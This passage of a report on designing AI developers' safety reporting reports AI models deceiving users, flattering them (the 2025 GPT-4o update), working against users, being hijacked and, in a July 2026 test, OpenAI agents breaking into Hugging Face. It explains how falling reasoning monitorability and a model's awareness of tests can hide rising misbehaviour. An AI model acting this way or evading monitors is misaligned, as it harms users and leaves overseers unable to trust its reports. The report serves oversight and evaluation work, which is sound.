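Critics of the 2025 framework objected that MASK results are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. A model could be consistently honest on the test and still help someone build a weapon. It could also lie readily in the test's scenarios without ever trying to escape human control.

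The new grading gives this objection some support. The reported rate fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 when SpaceXAI stopped counting obvious role-play. If most of that fall came from the grading, the earlier scores mainly measured how readily Grok role-plays when asked, and the rise from 43% to 49% was less worrying than it sounds. Regrading Grok 4.20's stored answers under the new rule would have shown how much of the fall came from the grading, but the cards don't include this comparison.

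But if MASK was a poor indicator, xAI's only numerical limit related to loss of control applied to the wrong measure. xAI had no limits for hijacking or harmful agent tasks, where a high score is much more directly connected to damage.

The Grok scores show that a developer's published scores can worsen substantially while the developer still considers its models acceptable. They don't show a slow decline like the one in the worked series. Dishonesty and sycophancy rose and then fell, and hijacking jumped all at once. Three main releases over eight months can't establish a trend, especially with different prompts and a modified test.

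### Ratings in words at Anthropic, and a weaker monitor at OpenAI

Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. Both ratings were compatible with release. The rating makes this change visible, whereas a score can drift within a band unnoticed. But the words don't show how far the estimate moved, which may have been just across the boundary or much further. The higher rating could also mean that Anthropic had become less certain, rather than that the model behaved worse.

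OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect misbehaviour by reading what a model writes as it reasons. A decline in monitorability is unusual because it also makes other indicators less reliable. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 0.10% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, so it flags 0.09% of tasks. If a new model misbehaves in 0.12% of tasks but the monitor catches only 60% of those cases, it flags about 0.07% of tasks, and the new model looks safer even though it misbehaves more often.

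The lower flag rate OpenAI found for Astra on replayed coding tasks could still reflect a real improvement. Astra had fewer than half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the monitor would have to miss more than half of what it used to catch to explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer should publish monitorability next to any score that depends on a monitor.

### A sudden change for comparison

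In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they proposed. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update before the end of the month. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pre-release test results had looked good but that it had not tested for sycophancy. xAI cites the episode in its framework as a reason to measure sycophancy in its own models.

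OpenAI had no indicator for sycophancy but still found out quickly, because the change was large and millions of people saw it at once. xAI had an indicator, which rose from 7% to 19% between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, but the company released the model with a statement that training had reduced sycophancy. Complaints are a fairly good way to detect sudden changes that annoy users, but a poor way to detect gradual ones, especially when users like the result, as many do when a model agrees with them.

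### Improvements, and who measures them

Some safety scores have improved. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra caused far fewer harmful outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol under the same instructions. Grok's tendency to work against its user fell from 23% to 14% over three models in the same audit. So it would be wrong to assume that safety scores generally decline as models become more capable.

All of these figures come from the companies that built the models, and those companies choose which tests to continue. The comparison by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI is more independent and found lower safety scores in newer models, but it mixed models from different companies and of different sizes. To find out whether one company's safeguards are weakening, an outside body would have to run the same tests on each of that company's main releases and publish every score, including those on tests the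 company has stopped reporting.

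## How should AI developers' reporting be designed?

xAI's system cards contained most of the figures a reader needed to notice the rise in dishonesty and the jump in hijacking. But the reader had to collect them from several documents, work out the margins of error and guess which changes came from the tests. Better reporting would mostly rearrange numbers that developers already have. Somebody has proposed or tried nearly every element of such a design, though usually for another purpose.

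### The number beside the colour

A developer that reports a result as a colour should print the measured value next to it, along with the number of prompts, the 95% interval and the version of the test. Readers can then tell a clear pass from a lucky one. Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate, for example, would have appeared with an interval of about 46% to 52%, which includes xAI's limit.

The closest thing to a standard for developers' reporting is STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer that follows it states how many questions the test has, which exact model version it tested, how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the result is. The checklist covers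 only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as readers can see that the design is bad.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partially. But for any single test, the Claude report met at most 11 and the Gemini report at most 5. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the Gemini report was the only one to give confidence intervals and the only one to omit human experts' scores. Each company could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by copying the others' practices.

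The same virology test shows why the version matters. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so the ability seemed unchanged. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later ran their harder format, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. They recommended that format only after OpenAI's report came out, but readers still need to know which format was used to tell whether the ability has stayed level or the test has stopped measuring changes in it.

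Developers may object that details help attackers. Knowing that a model answered 17 of 1,000 harmful prompts is of little use to a criminal, but example questions about weapons could be useful. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the report.

That reply only partly works for trends. If a developer publishes that refusals have weakened for one type of weapon or in one language, attackers learn where to try before the developer has a fix. The developer could announce the overall decline at once, give an outside evaluator the full breakdown, and withhold it from the public until the repair is finished. The public would have to trust the evaluator in the meantime, and the delay should have a limit, because a developer could otherwise call the repair unfinished for years.

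### Two comparisons for every indicator

Each reading should appear beside the fixed baseline and the previous release's reading, so that readers can see both gradual and sudden changes. STREAM helps by counting only information in the model report itself, so a developer can't send readers to an older document for half of a comparison. But a developer can meet all 28 criteria without including any results from earlier models, because each report is assessed on its own. A version for trends would need another criterion requiring the developer to repeat every reading from the baseline to the previous release.

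Developers must also keep the list of indicators fixed. A developer that chooses new comparisons for each report will sometimes leave out indicators that got worse, even without meaning to. If it retires a test, it should publish the last result and the reason for the change, and run the old and new tests together for at least one release. This rule would have required xAI to explain what happened to its political bias score.

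If a company publishes an indicator for years, its engineers will want to improve the number. Writing new prompts every month and keeping a random subset secret protects against direct training on the test. These measures protect less well against training on the test's style, because the same team tends to write similar prompts. Occasional prompts from outsiders would help, but no developer can rule the problem out completely.

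### One rule for the level and another for the trend

The developer needs both a level threshold and a trend rule. The threshold stops a release when the level is unacceptable, even if the model was unsafe from the start and never declined. The trend rule, for example a cumulative sum (CUSUM) measured from a fixed baseline, starts an investigation when the indicator is declining but its level is still acceptable.

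Even a decline that seems minor can be worth investigating. In its 2000 letter on the colour scheme for reactors, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards worried that green findings could mask a weakness in a whole programme. Poor maintenance might first cause an unimportant component to fail, which would rate green, and later an important one. Similarly, if a model answers slightly more questions about petty fraud, a change in training may have weakened its refusals about weapons too.

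The same letter contains the best argument for keeping a single threshold. The committee's members disagreed about where the thresholds should be, but agreed that the new process made the regulator's decisions more objective, predictable and understandable to the public and the industry. A company's board can understand "release below 3%" without any training in statistics, but if the report shows a green light and a trend flag together, somebody will ask which one counts.

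The light determines whether the product may be released, and the flag determines whether someone has to look for a cause. The two can still conflict if a flag is open on release day. Managers can then ignore the flag, which makes the trend rule pointless, or delay the release, which turns the rule into a second threshold that nobody agreed to. The developer has to decide in advance how to handle that case. A sensible rule would be to hold the release until the follow-up test is complete.

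### How many prompts, and how often?

It is better for developers to start from what they need to detect than to start with the test they have and find out later what it can detect. Suppose the developer in the worked series tracks 20 indicators every month and will tolerate one false alarm about every two years across all of them. A CUSUM with the usual settings gives a false alarm about every 465 readings, so 20 such charts would together give one about every 23 months, which is close enough to the two-year target.

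Next, the developer chooses the smallest decline it must find. With a million harmful requests a month, a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% means 5,000 extra harmful answers a month. Suppose the developer wants to detect a sudden rise of that size within four months on average, after about 20,000 extra answers. The CUSUM takes 4.0 readings on average to detect a shift of two standard deviations, so half a percentage point has to equal two standard deviations. The standard deviation σ of a reading must therefore be 0.25 points. For n independent prompts and a true rate p,

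n = p(1 − p)/σ² = 0.01 × 0.99/0.0025² = 1,584

or about 1,600 prompts a month. The table shows what other sample sizes would achieve.

| Prompts a month | Standard deviation of a reading | Average wait for the signal | Extra harmful answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 points | 10.4 months | 52,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 points | about 5 months | about 26,000 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 points | 4.0 months | 20,000 |
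| 3,600 | 0.17 points | 2.6 months | 13,000 |

The gain is smaller when the decline is gradual. In the worked series without noise, using 1,600 prompts a month produces the signal only one month earlier, at the 7th reading instead of the 8th.

If the developer rewords each request in ten ways and the results are correlated as in the earlier example, it needs about 8,700 prompts instead of 1,600. The counts are too small to follow a bell curve closely, so the developer should simulate the rule before using it and raise the alarm value if false alarms are too frequent. A larger monthly test also requires a more precise baseline, because a baseline error that used to be small compared with the noise now accumulates in the sum.

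The total number of prompts matters more than how the developer spreads them over the month. Whether it runs 400 prompts a week or 1,600 a month, it will detect the half-point rise after roughly three months, provided it adjusts each chart to its schedule and keeps false alarms equally rare. But with weekly tests, it will notice a badly broken safeguard within days.

Detecting a slow decline is harder for a developer that tests only at release, because with four releases a year it takes a year to collect four readings. The developer could instead compare two models in one large test, but to have an 80% chance of flagging a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%, it would need to run about 7,700 prompts on each model. That is feasible for short questions that can be graded automatically.

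Detecting a small decline isn't feasible with expensive tests, such as those in which a model works for hours with tools and a person checks the result. With 100 such tasks and a failure rate of 10%, the rate would have to rise to about 25% for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a significant change. The objection that developers have too few releases to see trends can therefore be answered well for cheap tests but not for expensive ones. For those, developers should at least report the smallest decline the test was likely to detect, so that readers know "no significant change" might be consistent with a doubling of the failure rate.

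Small developers may object to the cost. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a template for companies whose models are not among the most capable. The template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, starts with preliminary, low-cost tests and adds further measures once a model crosses a threshold for general capability. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for the STREAM criteria and found that a few sentences are enough for many of them.

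A small company should be able to run 1,600 prompts each month, keep a fixed baseline and log changes, but it may not be able to manage live monitoring or outside evaluators. Exempting small companies from those two requirements is reasonable if their models are weak. However, a small company with a very capable model is as dangerous as a large one, so the exemption should depend on the model's capability, as in METR's template, rather than the company's size.

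### Deciding on the response in advance

If nobody has agreed in advance how to respond to a signal, the people who receive it will negotiate the response while a release is waiting. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause in development. They also found that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Under STREAM, developers should name the results that would prove their conclusions wrong, but none of the three reports Reed and colleagues examined did so concretely.

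OpenAI has tried a much stricter rule for security alerts. During a test in July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new procedure. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

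A trend flag is less urgent, but it can use the same principle. Suppose the developer has two weeks to test the model on 5,000 new prompts, and the flag stands unless the model answers fewer than 62 of them. If the true rate is still 1.0%, the expected number is 50, and the flag would wrongly stand between 5% and 6% of the time. If the rate has risen to 1.5%, the expected number is 75, and the developer would wrongly clear the flag about as often. At 1.7%, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

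If the retest confirms the flag, the developer looks for the cause and sets a date for a repair. One named person should be responsible for this. The developer should also decide beforehand whether it may release a model while a confirmed flag is open, and who would have to sign off on the release.

The retest is also the best answer to the objection that false alarms lead people to ignore alarms. With 20 indicators, the charts raise a false alarm about every two years, and the retest confirms about one in 18 of these. If the baselines are right, senior managers would hear of a confirmed false alarm about once every 35 years.

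Staff can also become indifferent to alarms after seeing ones that reflect real but harmless shifts in an indicator, such as those caused by a change in how the grader treats borderline answers. Staff who have explained away five of these will be quick to explain away the sixth. The developer can publish how many alarms it has had and how each one ended. This won't prevent the habit, but it lets outsiders notice if the outcome is always "no action".

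### Safety cases

A developer can also make the response part of a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). One claim in a chatbot's safety case might be that its safeguards refuse harmful requests as reliably as when the developer first approved them. A confirmed trend flag would contradict that claim, so the developer would have to repair the safeguards or rewrite the argument.

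On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold would be useful alongside any behaviour score, because a model's growing awareness of tests can hide a decline in its behaviour. The guidelines also propose a live monitor that automatically pauses a training run before it causes harm.

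OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

The September guidelines don't cover models in use, whose safeguards might weaken between releases. More generally, the company that wants to release a model usually writes its safety case, and a skilled author can find a separate explanation for each bad reading, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. A safety case should therefore contain the whole series of readings and the original baseline, not only the latest reading and the reason for accepting it.

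### A log of changes

The developer should publish a dated log of every change to a baseline, threshold, test or grader, with the reason for each change. Stelling and colleagues want such logs so that outsiders can tell whether a change improved or weakened a threshold.

The log is useful only if nobody can change it unnoticed. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for records of what AI agents did, partly to prevent accidental edits. A developer could store its log and its old system cards the same way. This would be one of the cheapest parts of the design and would have resolved many of the questions about xAI's scores.

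Record-keeping has attracted less research than the tests themselves. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) looked for unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, but left out monitoring, review, recording and reporting to keep the survey manageable. They may add these topics later.

### Testing between releases

The developer should run its monthly test on the live system, with the usual filters and system prompt, so that the test also covers faults like the ones on Anthropic's servers in 2025. The worked series is a test of this kind and continues in months when no release is due.

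Monitoring real use costs more than running the monthly prompts. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to most settings where people use its frontier models, inside and outside the company. A company that can afford only one method should probably start with the monthly prompts, because they give a cleaner trend.

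Unreleased models need reporting too, because employees may use them for months before customers do. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single format for reporting this use that would satisfy three sets of rules, including the EU's Code of Practice. If companies adopted a common format and kept it unchanged, successive reports would be easier to compare. For released models, METR (2025) includes monitoring in a template framework that any company may copy.

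### Giving outsiders the whole series

A developer that chooses, runs, grades and publishes its own tests can hide a decline at any of those steps. An outside body should therefore receive every reading, including those from retired tests and unreleased models, along with the result for each prompt. It could then redraw the charts and check the false-alarm rate.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

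Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except for user data, legal material and model architecture. It adds that Anthropic can't forbid publication but can require METR to redact information in categories the two agreed on beforehand.

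OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they divide the work as follows:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
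- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training.

Critics consider this less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, and that OpenAI conceded METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these points come from the published terms. Other terms are better, according to Apollo's announcement, which is quoted in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

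Time is the main problem for outside evaluators trying to detect slow decline. Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI, which is long enough to examine how the company works but allows only four monthly readings. A short visit can still help if the company shares its archive and the evaluators can rerun old models. Otherwise, they need a permanent arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Of these, repeatable tests matter most for detecting a trend.

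METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic shows what internal data can add. METR studied scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. METR was tracking capability, but having the complete series offers the same advantage for tracking safeguards.

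The report also shows the limits of such access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the company had redacted a lot. He acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would have helped competitors go faster. One METR employee thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If the threshold had been numerical, readers could have compared the estimate with it directly.

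Evaluators also need to be independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right for whoever keeps the indicator series, because a firm with a large contract at stake would find it hard to report a gradual decline that it could instead describe as noise.

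A government body could keep the series instead. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents trends from two years of results. The report concentrates on what the models can do, but the institute could also publish trends in each company's safeguards.

### A specimen page

The page below is for an invented developer, Fennimore AI, at the 8th reading of the worked series. The interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works better for low percentages than taking the reading plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

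| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of harmful prompts that the model answers |
| Model | Fenn 2.3, live system with its usual filters and system prompt |
| Test | Version 4, 1,000 new prompts, none of them rewordings |
| Reading, month 8 | 17 of 1,000, or 1.7% (95% interval 1.1% to 2.7%) |
| **Level** | **Green** (amber from 3%, red from 5%) |
| Fixed baseline | 1.0%, from 12,000 prompts in the year before month 1. Change: +0.7 points |
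| Previous release | Fenn 2.2, 1.4% in month 5. Change: +0.3 points, within noise |
| All readings | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7% |
| **Trend** | **Flagged** (CUSUM 5.7, alarm value 5) |
| What the test can find | A sudden rise of 0.5 points, after about five months on average |
| Remarks about being tested | In 3% of runs (2% in month 1) |
| Response | Retest on 5,000 new prompts within two weeks. The flag stands at 62 or more answers. Responsible: head of safeguards |
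| Releases | None until the retest is complete |
| Changes since month 1 | New grader in month 6. It changed none of the grades when applied to month 5's stored answers |
| Raw data | Sent to the outside evaluator on the day of the test |

With a traffic light alone, Fennimore's managers would have received their eighth green report in a row. The interval on this page lies entirely below the amber threshold, so the level is acceptable by the company's own standard, but it also lies entirely above the baseline, so the level is worse than it used to be. Managers would not have seen this by comparing the release with the previous one, because a rise of 0.3 points is only about half a standard error.

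A trend line through the series reaches amber in about 13 months, but eight readings are too few to estimate the slope very precisely. If the rate is rising by 0.2 points a month, which is also consistent with the data, it will reach amber in less than seven months.

Even a well-designed page depends on the test behind it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative about settings other than those tested. Fennimore's figures show that the model has become more willing to answer this kind of prompt, but not how it would respond to an attacker who spreads a request over many conversations. The company would need a separate indicator for that.

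If the retest clears the flag, Fennimore should print the result on the next page and restart the sum at half the alarm value, so that a real decline would raise the flag again sooner. If the retest confirms the flag, Fennimore should print the cause, if known, and the date of the repair on the next page. The baseline should stay at 1.0% in either case.
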